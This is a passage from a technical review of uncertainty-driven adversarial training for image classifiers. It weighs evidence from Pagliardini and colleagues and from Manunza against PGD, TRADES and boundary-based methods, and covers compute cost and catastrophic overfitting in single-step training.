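Higher clean accuracy at the same training radius is limited evidence of a better trade-off, because the same radius can be less demanding under UDP than under PGD. Comparing clean accuracy at equal robustness is more useful, but the results above allow this only roughly. On augmented CIFAR-10, UDPR comes closest to PGD in robustness, but its clean accuracy is 0.4 points lower. On Fashion-MNIST at radius 0.05, UDP-PGD exceeds PGD by 3.4 points in clean accuracy and 1 point in robust accuracy, but TRADES nearly matches UDP-PGD's clean accuracy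 and is 2.2 points more robust.

### Perturbing the internal representation

The latent form of the method produced some of the largest differences between UTA and PGD training. In Manunza's first experiment, the encoder was a small convolutional network, trained on clean images and then frozen. Only the two-layer classifier after it trained on perturbations, with a radius of 5 and between 2 and 256 search steps. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, more steps reduced the clean and robust accuracy of PGD training, while both stayed roughly stable with UTA.

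Robust accuracy in that experiment was low for every method, at most about a quarter on MNIST and a fifth on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give a tenth. The attacks also acted on the network's internal representation, whereas a real attacker normally controls only the image, so these figures mostly measure how stable the training was.

Manunza's second latent experiment is more relevant to security because its attacks altered the MNIST images themselves. The encoder and classifier trained together, an ensemble of five networks supplied the uncertainty estimate, and the training radius ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Over three runs, UTA averaged higher clean accuracy and much higher robustness than latent PGD. The experiment does not show whether latent UTA is better than ordinary PGD on pixels, the method most people would otherwise use.

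In their latent test on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 2,500 images, Pagliardini and colleagues measured only clean accuracy.

| Method | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 48.2 ± 0.9% |
| Latent PGD | 37.3 ± 0.3% |
| Latent TRADES | 46.9 ± 0.3% |
| Latent UDPR | 53.1 ± 0.9% |
| Latent UDP-PGD | 52.5 ± 0.3% |

The gain over ordinary training, 4.9 points for UDPR and 4.3 for UDP-PGD, is the more useful result. Latent PGD scored 10.9 points below ordinary training, which suggests that the shared settings were too strong for it. Weaker settings might have brought it much closer to ordinary training, but the paper reports only one radius, step size and number of steps.

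*Maximizing Entropy on Adversarial Examples Can Improve Generalization* (Setlur, 2022) offers some indirect support. Its method generates images with unclear labels and trains the network to be unconfident about them. Adding this to existing techniques raised test accuracy by 1% to 3%, with larger gains when data were scarce. Ambiguous generated examples therefore helped noticeably with small datasets in both methods. But Setlur's result is not a replication of UDP's, because UDP has the opposite training aim of teaching the network to give such examples their original labels with confidence.

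### Larger networks

Clean accuracy under UDP falls as the training radius grows, so Pagliardini and colleagues tested whether a larger network could recover it. On Fashion-MNIST, with a training radius of 0.1, they multiplied the width of LeNet's convolutional layers and first fully connected layers by factors from 2 to 12. The widest network had more than 100 times as many weights as the original. With enough extra width, UDP gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary training.

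However, the ordinary network in that comparison kept its original size. Extra width would probably have helped it too, particularly as LeNet is tiny by modern standards. The experiment shows that UDP benefits from extra capacity, as Mądry and colleagues found for PGD in 2017, but not that it beats ordinary training at the same size. Without PGD or TRADES models of matching widths, it also does not show whether UDP benefits more than they do.

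The paper refers readers to its main Fashion-MNIST results for the robustness of these larger networks. Those results cover original-size models with training radii of 0.3 and 0.5, but no model with a radius of 0.1. The paper therefore publishes no robustness figure to support its claim that the enlarged networks beat ordinary training on clean images while being much more robust.

### Transfer from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100

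The last experiment tests for simplicity bias. If a network has learned a wider set of features, those features should be more useful for a new task. Pagliardini and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, kept their internal features fixed, and trained a new classifier on them for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

| CIFAR-10 training | Radius selected for robust accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Radius selected for trade-off | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
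|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 42.5 ± 0.3% | none | 42.5 ± 0.3% |
| TRADES | 0.03 | 42.7 ± 0.1% | 0.02 | 43.1 ± 0.3% |
| PGD | 0.02 | 42.6 ± 0.1% | 0.01 | 43.3 ± 1.2% |
| UDP-PGD | 0.06 | 45.3 ± 0.3% | 0.04 | 45.7 ± 0.6% |

UDP-PGD gains about 3 points over ordinary training, while PGD and TRADES barely differ from it. This is one of the paper's clearer results because the gain appears under both selections and is usually several times larger than the spread between runs. It also fits the theory that UDP should help a network use features that ordinary training neglects.

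Transfer accuracy is an indirect measure of simplicity bias. Features could transfer better because they are more numerous, or because the perturbed images acted as data augmentation for networks that otherwise had none. In the second case, random crops and mirror images might produce a similar gain. The paper does not report the same test on the augmented CIFAR-10 models, which would help to separate these explanations. CIFAR-100 images are also the same size and kind as CIFAR-10 images, so the result is weak evidence about transfer to very different images.

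### Selection, scale and baselines

Manunza's thesis describes separate validation images, but the 2022 paper mentions none. Its training radius and other settings were chosen by robust accuracy, apparently using the same test results that it reports. The best of many noisy results is usually higher than the true value. If eight settings had the same true accuracy and each measurement had a random error of about 0.5 points, the highest measurement would be about 0.7 points too high on average. Since every method went through the same selection, much of this error should cancel when they are compared. The remaining error is unlikely to explain a lead of several points, but it could easily account for the smaller trade-off leads of 0.4 to 0.9 points.

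Selecting one model for two or three test radii also makes the comparison less precise. A developer concerned about attacks at 0.03 would select a model for that radius alone. The PGD model without augmentation was trained at only 0.02 and scored 31.2% at 0.03. The best PGD model in the search at that radius would have scored at least that much. Likewise, the best UDP-PGD model would have scored at least 33.4%, so the gap between the two could be larger or smaller than 2.2 points.

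The models and datasets are small. The 2022 paper uses LeNet and ResNet-18, the thesis adds one Wide ResNet, and none of the experiments includes ImageNet. CIFAR-100 appears only as the target of the transfer test. The best UDP result on augmented CIFAR-10 at radius 0.03 is 45.3%, far below the robust accuracy of current leaderboard models at a similar radius, though those models are much larger and trained on far more data. Pagliardini and colleagues state that they did not aim for state-of-the-art results.

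The baselines, PGD from 2017 and TRADES from 2019, were already old in 2022. Weight averaging and adversarial weight perturbation could have improved them, and perhaps UDP as well, but neither work combines UDP with them. The experiments also omit an obvious baseline, a 2020 method that the paper calls the most similar to its own. That method stops a loss-based search early to limit how far an image goes past the boundary.

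All of this evidence comes from one group, so the thesis and the 2022 paper do not independently confirm each other. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists the work of Pagliardini and colleagues only as a preprint. Searches for the paper's title and the method's name found no public peer review or independent replication, although a later paper on another subject could have included UDP among its baselines. The 2022 paper links to its code, so other researchers could use a single graphics card to rerun the CIFAR-10 comparison with a validation set, more seeds and a TRADES baseline.

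## Whether the accuracy gain comes from uncertainty or from a weaker attack

UDP-trained networks keep more clean accuracy than PGD-trained ones at the same training radius. Pagliardini and colleagues argue that this happens because PGD pushes images into another class and the network trains on them with their old, now wrong, labels, whereas a search for uncertainty stops at the class boundary. But the search for uncertainty may be a weaker attack that finds less harmful changes than PGD within the same radius. Any weaker attack would make adversarial training more like ordinary training, so it should raise clean accuracy and lower robustness even if targeting uncertainty has no benefit of its own.

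The two explanations lead to different predictions. If wrong labels cause the loss of accuracy, PGD training should reduce accuracy only slightly at radii too small to change an image's class. If the weaker attack explains the gain, methods that weaken the PGD attack without measuring uncertainty should improve accuracy about as much as uncertainty-based training does.

### Distances between real classes

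Suppose two images of different classes are a distance d apart in the ℓ∞ norm. If d is at most 2ε, their permitted regions overlap, and PGD training pushes the network to assign both labels to points in the overlap. If d is greater than 2ε, the regions are separate and some classifier can label every point in both correctly. At the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, 2ε is about 0.063.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the distances between classes in several image datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and found that they were more than twice the usual attack radius. They concluded that a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust on such data, so the trade-off seen in practice must come largely from how networks learn and generalise.

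Pagliardini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 histogram does not contradict this, because it uses straight-line distance. The regions of radius 8/255 around two images overlap only if no colour value differs by more than 0.063 between the images, on a 0-to-1 scale. Each image has 3,072 values, so the straight-line distance between them can then be at most about 3.5. A larger distance rules out an overlap, but a smaller one does not establish it, because the whole difference may lie in a few pixels.

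Robust accuracy gives a rough check on how far apart images from different classes are. The RobustBench leader classifies 73.71% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. If those predictions stay correct under every perturbation of size up to ε, any two of these images from different classes must be more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, both could be perturbed into the same input, which the network would have to assign to two classes.

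But separation between images does not show exactly where the true class boundary lies. It could pass close to one image and far from the other. In the small test by Bartoldson and colleagues, people misread about 10% of attacked images, which suggests that wrong labels do occur at 8/255, but for a minority of images. The finding from Yang and colleagues also covers only the usual radii. Pagliardini and colleagues trained at radii of up to 0.08 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on Fashion-MNIST, where wrong labels are a much more plausible reason for PGD to fail.

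### The true boundary and the network's boundary

The argument about wrong labels concerns the true class boundary, where the correct label changes. At best, UDP stops at the network's current boundary, which can be far from the true one.

For example, suppose an image is 0.10 from the true boundary but only 0.01 from the network's current one. PGD with a radius of 0.03 can move it 0.02 past the network's boundary, still 0.07 short of the true one. The original label is still correct there, so the network learns from a real mistake. UDP stops at about the network's boundary, 0.01 from the original image, and so trains on an easier example. Since the label is correct in both cases, stopping early only removes some of the pressure to move the boundary.

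In the diagrams Pagliardini and colleagues use to explain the method, UDP and PGD produce the same perturbations whenever the radius is small enough to be safe. The perturbations match only if the network's own decision boundary lies beyond the radius, which is rarely true early in training. An undefended network's nearest boundary is usually much less than 8/255 from the input.

Accuracy also starts to fall at radii far too small to change an image's class. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained separate ResNet-18s with PGD at five radii, where 0 means ordinary training.

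| Training radius | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-100 clean | Tiny-ImageNet clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09% | 75.42% | 60.40% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 69.83% | 60.23% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 66.11% | 58.17% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 61.08% | 55.44% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 55.62% | 51.50% |

A radius of 1/255 lets an attack change each colour value by at most one level out of 255, too little to turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog. Adversarial training at this radius still lowers clean accuracy by 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.6 points on CIFAR-100, so something other than wrong labels must cause the loss, such as limited model capacity or the need to give up useful but fragile features. A weaker attack would reduce the loss whatever its cause.

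### Entropy with more than two classes

Entropy is highest exactly at the decision boundary when there are two classes, but with more classes, a search for high entropy can select a point that the network misclassifies over one on the boundary. The table shows four possible predictions in a four-class problem.

| Prediction | True class | Other classes | Entropy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 0.94 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.293 | 0.062 |
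| Tie between two classes | 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.332 | 1.609 |
| Tie between all four | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.386 | 1.386 |

The wrong prediction has almost twice the entropy of the two-way tie. A search that can reach both will end at the wrong prediction unless it can also reach the four-way tie.

Calculus shows what happens along the way. Write z_k for the logit of class k and p_k for its probability. The entropy changes with each logit as follows:

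∂H/∂z_k = −p_k · (log p_k + H)

This derivative is positive when p_k is below e⁻ᴴ, so the search pushes the less likely classes up and the more likely ones down. Suppose the true class and one rival both have a probability of 0.45 and a third class has 0.10. The entropy is 0.949, and the derivatives are −0.068 for each of the tied classes and +0.135 for the third, so the search continues from the tie towards the third class. The image stays on the boundary only if the pixel changes lower both tied logits equally, which is not guaranteed.

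The entropy gradient pushes only weakly towards a third class when that class has almost no probability. If its probability is 0.001 and the top two classes are nearly tied, the derivative of entropy with respect to its logit is only about 0.006. An entropy search may therefore behave much as it does with two classes when the network gives cat and dog similar probabilities and everything else almost none.

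A two-dimensional example in *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) supports this. They trained a small network on four classes and moved points using two kinds of search. The search that used entropy spread points out along the class boundaries, while the one that pushed points towards equal probabilities gathered them where all four classes meet.

The contrast is puzzling because the two searches, as Yuan and colleagues define them, have the same objective. For K classes, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prediction to equal probabilities is log K − H, where H is the prediction's entropy, so reducing the divergence is the same as raising the entropy. The difference could come from the implementation. If the code computed the divergence in the opposite direction, the search would push strongly to raise even probabilities near zero. The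 search for equal probabilities also had a random start and a limit on its radius, which the entropy search lacked. The example shows that entropy searches can follow boundaries when there are several classes, but it doesn't show that they always do.

Pagliardini and colleagues and Manunza both present perturbed CIFAR-10 images as evidence. They ran the PGD and UDP searches for 1,000 steps of size 0.001, with no limit on the radius. The PGD images became almost unrecognisable, while a person could still see the right class in the UDP images. But Manunza used a network trained only on clean images, whose boundaries are very close to the data. In Hou and Liu's tests, an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 kept only 2.21% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255. A search that stays near such a boundary hardly changes the picture, whichever side it ends on.

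### Uncertainty-targeted attacks on undefended networks

If entropy searches never crossed the decision boundary, they would be useless as attacks, because the network would still classify every perturbed image correctly. Manunza used entropy searches to attack networks trained only on clean images, with a perturbation radius of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
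|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0 ± 0.3% | 94.3 ± 1.9% |
| FGSM | 6.4 ± 1.5% | 14.7 ± 3.7% |
| PGD, 50 steps, ten restarts | 0% | 0% |
| UTA, 10 steps | 43.0 ± 3.6% | not reported |
| UTA, 50 steps, ten restarts | 34.5 ± 7.4% | 0% |

UTA is much weaker than PGD on MNIST, but it still makes the network misclassify about two thirds of the images. On CIFAR-10 it defeats the network completely. Manunza attributes the difference between the datasets to the low uncertainty of MNIST models, and also maintains that UTA perturbations do not cross the decision boundary. Taken literally, this last claim contradicts the CIFAR-10 result.

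It is compatible with a looser one, in which the searches stay near the boundary but often end just past it. The step size on CIFAR-10 was 2/255, which is large compared with an undefended network's margins. In Hou and Liu's tests, a single FGSM step of that size cut an ordinarily trained ResNet-18's accuracy from 95.09% to 47.46%. A search with such steps can jump back and forth across the boundary.

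Ten restarts then make the attack almost certain to succeed, even if a single search crosses the boundary only occasionally, because the attacker needs only one search to end on the wrong side. If each search had an even chance of doing so, independently of the others, all ten would fail on only about one image in a thousand. Dropout may add to the effect, because UTA estimated the entropy from five random passes, so the boundary that guided the search was not exactly the one that decided the final prediction.

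The MNIST searches took steps of 0.01, small compared with their radius, so they were less likely to overshoot. Ten of those steps can change a pixel by at most 0.1, which helps to explain why the ten-step attack was weaker. The 50-step attack could cover the full radius and still left a third of the images correctly classified. Some of those searches may have stalled at the start, because the entropy gradient vanishes when a network is so confident that the computer rounds its top probability to 1, much as the cross-entropy gradient does.

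Varying the step size should help distinguish overshoot from the many-class effect. If the attack overshoots the decision boundary, smaller steps should leave misclassified images closer to it, with a smaller gap between the top logit and the true class's logit. If the search prefers wrong predictions because their entropy is higher, the gap should remain however small the steps become.

Attacks on adversarially trained networks bear more directly on whether UTA is a weaker attack. Manunza reports these accuracies for CIFAR-10:

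| Test | PGD-trained network | UTA-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82 ± 6% | 88 ± 4% |
| UTA, 50 steps, ten restarts | 76 ± 1% | 60 ± 2% |
| PGD, 50 steps, ten restarts | 49 ± 6% | 46 ± 6% |

UTA lowers the PGD-trained network's accuracy by 6 points and PGD lowers it by 33, at the same radius and with the same number of steps and restarts. UTA is therefore a far weaker attack on a network that has already learned some robustness. The PGD-trained network is also 16 points more accurate than the UTA-trained one under UTA. If training on uncertain images gave a network special resistance, it should appear in this test.

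Manunza explains the result by describing UTA training as a "less disruptive version of PGD-AT", in which the radius adapts to each image. This is close to the weaker-attack explanation, and it leaves open whether measuring uncertainty is a better way to weaken PGD than the alternatives.

### Stopping a loss-based search early

A search can stop at the network's decision boundary without measuring uncertainty, because the training algorithm has the label and can check the prediction against it after every step. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) do this in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, with a method they call friendly adversarial training. It runs PGD until the network misclassifies the image, then stops after at most a few more steps. If the network never misclassifies the image, PGD runs for its full number of steps.

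Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that this approach can give competitive robustness, but argue that uncertainty handles the stopping more elegantly. With two classes, the two searches can produce nearly the same training image, although only UDP computes an entropy. In the earlier two-class example, UDP ends up alternating between logits of 0.2 and −0.4, and a friendly search with no extra steps stops at −0.4.

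If the network already misclassifies a clean image, a friendly search with no extra steps leaves the image unchanged, while UDP moves it back towards the decision boundary and makes it easier to classify. Making difficult images easier in this way could account for part of UDP's higher clean accuracy, and a comparison with friendly training would help to show whether it does.

*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) adapts the radius to each image more explicitly. For each correctly classified image, max-margin adversarial training looks for the shortest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary, then lowers the loss at that point, which pushes the boundary away. It uses the ordinary clean loss for misclassified images and limits the distance so that margins don't grow indefinitely. Max-margin training therefore has a radius that adapts locally, which Pagliardini and colleagues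 present as one of UDP's main advantages, but it finds the boundary using the label and the loss.

### Adding examples from near the boundary

An experiment with boundary images better indicates how much clean accuracy they can add without any measure of uncertainty. In *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, Hameed and Buesser (2022) run ten-step PGD as usual but also save the perturbed image when the network first misclassifies it. The network trains on both the saved image and the final one. PGD already produces the saved image, so including it requires only one extra forward pass.

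Hameed and Buesser combine this with two remedies for robust overfitting. Temporal ensembling penalises predictions that differ from a running average of the network's earlier predictions for the same image. They apply the other remedy, adversarial weight perturbation, only to images the network already fits well. The table gives results for ResNet-18s trained at 8/255, taken at each network's best epoch and averaged over five runs.

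| Dataset | Remedy | Clean, without boundary images | Clean, with them | AutoAttack, without | AutoAttack, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ensembling | 82.11% | 83.99% | 49.99% | 50.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 81.06% | 83.71% | 50.67% | 50.38% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ensembling | 56.43% | 58.78% | 26.19% | 25.99% |
| CIFAR-100 | Both | 56.60% | 62.50% | 27.08% | 26.57% |
| SVHN | Ensembling | 89.17% | 91.58% | 45.81% | 45.37% |
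| SVHN | Both | 91.53% | 92.43% | 51.57% | 51.27% |

Training on boundary images raised clean accuracy in all six comparisons, by 0.9 to 5.9 points, and never lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by more than about half a point. UDP-PGD also raised clean accuracy on augmented CIFAR-10, but it reduced robustness much more. The experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but training near the boundary clearly can help without an entropy search.

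However, these results do not isolate the effect of a weaker attack. Hameed and Buesser keep the full-strength PGD images, which probably explains why their models stay robust. They also add a second loss term, so the boundary images change the overall balance of training. Adding clean images to the same methods also raised clean accuracy, but it reduced robustness more than adding boundary images did. The closest UDP equivalent would keep the PGD images and add high-entropy ones, whereas UDPR adds high-entropy images to clean ones.

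Training on boundary images can also give high clean accuracy with almost no robustness. *LADDER* (Zhou, Tsang and Yin, 2022) fits a linear classifier to a trained network's internal representation, using 400 images. It moves each image's representation straight towards the linear boundary and uses a generator to turn the result back into an image. It then retrains the network on the original and generated images with equal weight. On SVHN, clean accuracy was 91.71%, compared with 87.75% for training on PGD examples and 93.85% for the undefended network.

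The comparison favours LADDER because the PGD examples had a radius of 0.3, about ten times the usual one for SVHN if colour values run from 0 to 1. Zhou and colleagues also assume in their main tests that attackers cannot see the defended network. On AutoAttack examples made without this access, LADDER had 62% accuracy and the PGD-trained network 73.18%. On PGD examples made the same way, LADDER had 16.82%, slightly below the undefended network's 17.16%. Zhou and colleagues call LADDER the best trade-off by average rank across clean accuracy and the attacks, but the undefended network ranks above the PGD-trained one on the same measure. LADDER probably gains most of its clean accuracy over PGD training because it differs little from ordinary training.

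### Varying the radius

Besides using entropy, UDP differs from PGD in taking a random number of search steps. With a radius of 0.06 and at most ten steps of 0.006, the average search takes about five steps and changes each pixel by at most 0.03. Training with UDP at a nominal radius of 0.06 may therefore be no more demanding than training with PGD at 0.03. This could help explain why UDP's best training radii in the 2022 paper were often larger than PGD's.

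Running fewer attack steps cannot explain all of the accuracy gain, because the algorithm in Manunza's thesis always runs every step, and UTA training there still gave higher clean accuracy than PGD. But the 2022 experiments change both the objective and the number of steps, so they cannot show how much each contributes.

Hou and Liu trained one network with PGD at radii drawn at random from 0 to 8/255. It scored 87.59% on clean images and 39.21% under twenty-step PGD at 8/255. A fixed radius of 8/255 gave 84.07% on clean images and 43.10% under attack, and a fixed radius of 4/255 gave 88.51% and 36.57%. Linear interpolation between the two fixed-radius networks gives about 37.9% under attack at 87.59% clean accuracy. The random radius therefore did about 1.3 points better, a small gain achieved without measuring uncertainty.

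Hou and Liu's main proposal, the Threat Conditional Network, appears to gain far more accuracy. It takes the attack radius as an extra input, uses it to rescale and shift its internal features, and trains on a mixture of radii weighted towards clean images. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 93.85% on clean images and 45.16% under twenty-step PGD at 8/255.

However, these figures come from different settings of the network, which the user chooses to match the expected attack strength. Accuracy is 93.85% on clean images with the setting at zero, and 45.16% under an 8/255 attack with the setting at 8/255. A real user seldom knows which setting applies. Fixing it at 8/255 lowers clean accuracy to 87.44%, while fixing it at zero lowers accuracy under the 8/255 attack to 11.68%.

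The advantage at 8/255 also disappears under a stronger attack. Under AutoAttack, the conditional network's accuracy is 25.28%, compared with 31.29% for plain PGD training at that radius. On a WideResNet-28-10, the figures are 24.47% and 37.51%. Hou and Liu write that their network matches or beats the best baseline at every radius under all three attacks they tried, but their AutoAttack results do not support this. The network's large drop in accuracy from PGD to AutoAttack suggests that some of its apparent robustness came from misleading gradients.

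### PGD with a smaller radius

The simplest way to weaken PGD is to reduce its radius. According to Hou and Liu, Gowal and colleagues found in 2020 that this can match the trade-offs of more elaborate training objectives. Hou and Liu's separate PGD networks show how the trade-off changes with the radius. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training radius | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
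|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 83.65% | 71.31% | 41.12% | 7.12% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 82.85% | 75.03% | 51.65% | 17.95% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 80.64% | 74.22% | 56.07% | 26.78% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 74.32% | 68.10% | 56.97% | 31.29% |

Halving PGD's training radius from 8/255 to 4/255 adds 4.4 points of clean accuracy and 6.1 points at a test radius of 2/255, but loses 4.5 points at 8/255. With data augmentation, UDP-PGD shows the same pattern relative to PGD. It gains 3.7 points on clean images and 4 points at radius 0.01 (about 2.6/255), but loses 10.5 points at 0.03 (about 7.7/255). A smaller PGD radius therefore produces the same pattern of gains and losses without using uncertainty, and apparently with a smaller loss of robustness.

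The size of that loss is less certain because Hou and Liu's baseline is weak. Hameed and Buesser also trained a ResNet-18 with plain PGD at 8/255, and theirs scored 48.04% under AutoAttack at its best epoch and 42.64% at the end of training. A better network trained at 8/255 would probably lose more when the radius was reduced, so UDP's loss of 10.5 points may be no worse than that of a well-trained PGD network with equal clean accuracy.

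How an attack is weakened also affects robustness. Hou and Liu lowered the weight of the TRADES penalty to 0.2, which gave 91.49% clean accuracy but only 27.58% under twenty-step PGD at 2/255. Plain PGD training at 2/255 gave almost the same clean accuracy, 91.11%, but 79.28% under the same attack. Two methods can be weakened to about the same clean accuracy and still differ widely in robustness, so UDP could still be a better way to weaken PGD than a smaller radius.

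The results without data augmentation give some support to that possibility. The PGD networks that Pagliardini and colleagues selected by trade-off score already had small radii, and UDP-PGD still scored higher in every comparison. A smaller radius therefore does not explain all of the gain there, but robust overfitting, the random number of steps or the gentler treatment of misclassified images might explain the rest. With augmentation, the PGD networks trained at radii of 0.01 and 0.02 would provide a control for radius, but the paper does not give their scores.

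This evidence suggests that most of UDP's extra clean accuracy at ordinary radii more likely comes from a weaker attack than from uncertainty. The wrong-label argument is stronger at very large radii, where PGD breaks down and UDP does not, but friendly and max-margin training would probably avoid that breakdown too.

### An experiment that could decide

A comparison could separate these causes by varying the search and the number of steps independently. Three searches are enough: ordinary PGD, PGD that stops when it crosses the boundary, and UDP. Running each with either a fixed or a random number of steps would give six methods.

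| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| PGD and stopped PGD | The effect of stopping at the boundary |
| Stopped PGD and UDP | The effect of using entropy instead of the label |
| Fixed and random steps, same search | The effect of varying the length of the search |

The experiment would train networks with each method at six or more radii, from 1/255 to well above 8/255, to produce a curve of clean accuracy against robust accuracy. A single network per method cannot answer the question, because its clean and robust accuracy depend on the training radius. The evaluation would use AutoAttack at several radii. The learning rate and final epoch would be chosen on a separate validation set. Training should include data augmentation, since it changed the ranking of UDP and PGD in the earlier experiments.

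The methods should also have equal compute, counted in forward and backward passes. Stopped searches and random-length searches finish sooner, so they could train for more epochs within the same budget. Five runs per setting would be enough to detect a difference of about one point if runs vary by about half a point, as they did in the 2022 paper. With six radii, that makes 180 runs of a ResNet-18.

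The curves would then allow a comparison at equal robustness. In Hou and Liu's table, a straight line between the PGD networks trained at 4/255 and 8/255 gives 29.0% robust accuracy at 8/255 for a clean accuracy of 86.3%. Under the same training conditions, a UDP network with 86.3% clean accuracy would improve on PGD only if its robust accuracy were clearly above 29.0%.

If UDP's curve coincides with PGD's, UDP's higher clean accuracy at a given radius comes only from a weaker attack, and users could get the same result by reducing PGD's radius. If UDP and stopped PGD coincide with each other and both lie above PGD, stopping at the boundary is useful but the entropy is unnecessary. To show that uncertainty itself helps, UDP must lie above stopped PGD with the same step rule. Even then, the advantage could come from clean images that the network misclassifies, because UDP makes them easier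 and stopped PGD leaves them unchanged. Running UDP only on images that the network already classifies correctly would test this.

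## Computing cost and the failure of single-step training

Adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training because it searches for a perturbation before every weight update. Each step of UDP's search takes as much computation as a PGD step, or more if several networks or dropout samples estimate the uncertainty. Researchers usually reduce the computation by cutting the search to a single step, but single-step training can suddenly destroy a network's robustness.

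### Passes per training batch

A forward pass runs a batch of images through the network, and a backward pass computes gradients. Ordinary training needs one pair of passes per batch. FGSM training needs two pairs, one to build the perturbation and one to update the weights, and PGD training with K steps needs K + 1. Single-model UDP also needs K + 1, and computing an entropy from ten probabilities adds almost no time compared with a pass.

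With T samples, each search step takes T forward passes, plus a backward pass through all of them to compute the gradient of the entropy.

| Training method | Pairs of passes per batch | With K = 10 and T = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM | 2 | 2 |
| PGD | K + 1 | 11 |
| UDP, single network | K + 1 | 11 |
| UDP, T dropout samples | KT + 1 | 51 |
| UDP, ensemble of T networks | KT + T | 55 |

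The ensemble needs slightly more computation than dropout because all five of its networks need a weight update. A graphics card can process the samples in parallel, which takes less time but more memory. The Gaussian-process network in the thesis is an exception. Manunza points out that PGD and UTA need the same amount of computation on it because it draws 32 samples for every prediction anyway.

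These figures are calculated from pass counts, not measured. Pagliardini and colleagues report no training times, and Manunza says only that single-model UTA is about as fast as PGD with the same number of steps. Training time is not exactly proportional to the pass count, because the search does not need gradients for the weights, and because loading data and validating the network take time under any method. In *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), PGD training on CIFAR-10 took about 3.5 times as long as FGSM training, while the ratio of pass counts is 4 for seven-step PGD and 5.5 for ten-step PGD.

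### Random steps, larger radii and tuning

The 2022 version of UDP draws a random number of search steps that averages K/2, so with K = 10, training needs an average of six pairs of passes instead of eleven. A simple implementation may lose most of this reduction, because the CIFAR-10 experiments used batches of 256 images, and almost every such batch contains an image that has drawn the maximum of nine steps. If the program runs the whole batch until the longest search ends, it needs ten pairs. To need fewer, it has to remove finished images from the batch or draw one number for all of them.

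UDP also runs a forward and a backward pass for every step it takes after an image has reached the decision boundary. Friendly adversarial training avoids most of these passes by stopping at the boundary.

Larger radii need more steps, since a search with step size α takes at least ε/α steps to reach the edge of a region of radius ε. With α fixed at 0.01, Manunza's searches grew from 10 steps at a radius of 0.1 to 60 at 0.6. A larger α would avoid the extra steps but let the search overshoot the boundary further. At the radii selected on augmented CIFAR-10 (0.08 for UDP-PGD and 0.03 for PGD), UDP-PGD would need 2.7 times as many steps of the same size as PGD to reach the edge, which more than cancels the reduction in steps from random step counts.

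Choosing the radius can take more compute than any single training run. Trying eight radii from 0.01 to 0.08 with ten search steps takes as much compute as 88 ordinary runs, and varying the step size or random seed would add more. Pagliardini and colleagues claim that UDP is less sensitive to the radius, which would make much of this search unnecessary. Manunza sees a particular advantage for new datasets, where nobody knows a good radius yet, and for online learning, where future data is not yet available.

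Clean accuracy fell more slowly under UDP, which supports the claim. Robust accuracy supports it less clearly, because the best UDP-PGD radius still varied from 0.04 to 0.08 across the SVHN and CIFAR-10 experiments, and the researchers had to search the same range as for PGD to find it.

PGD also has a natural default that UDP lacks. A developer who expects attacks of radius 8/255 can train at 8/255 and get a reasonable result, but could not have inferred from test radii of 0.01 and 0.03 that UDP should be trained at 0.08. UDP may therefore need more tuning than PGD when the threat is known. Eight UDP runs at an average of six pairs per batch take 48 times as much compute as an ordinary run, while one ten-step PGD run takes 11 times as much.

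### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training takes only about twice as much computation as ordinary training, but it often ends in catastrophic overfitting. Within about an epoch, accuracy under multi-step attacks falls to nearly zero while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply. Manunza's FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 networks finished with 84% accuracy on clean images, 91% under FGSM and 0% under PGD with restarts. Because accuracy was higher under FGSM than on clean images, FGSM had stopped making the images harder to classify. *SORA* (2026) notes that the collapse is most common in single-step training but not confined to it.

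FGSM fails in this way when the loss is far from linear within the radius. Suppose there are two classes, and the loss along the attack direction is 0.1 + 8t(1 − t), where t is the distance from the original image as a fraction of the radius. The slope is positive at t = 0, so FGSM takes a full step to t = 1, where the loss is 0.1, the same as at the start. PGD with steps of a quarter of the radius finds a loss of 1.6 after one step and 2.1 after two, which is high enough that the network misclassifies the image. Training on the FGSM image does almost nothing to correct that error. Weight updates can therefore lower the training loss by bending the loss surface instead of making the network robust.

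If the loss surface bends a little further, the attack lowers the loss. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls images where this happens abnormal adversarial examples. A few of them appear before the collapse, and penalizing them prevented it with very little extra computation.

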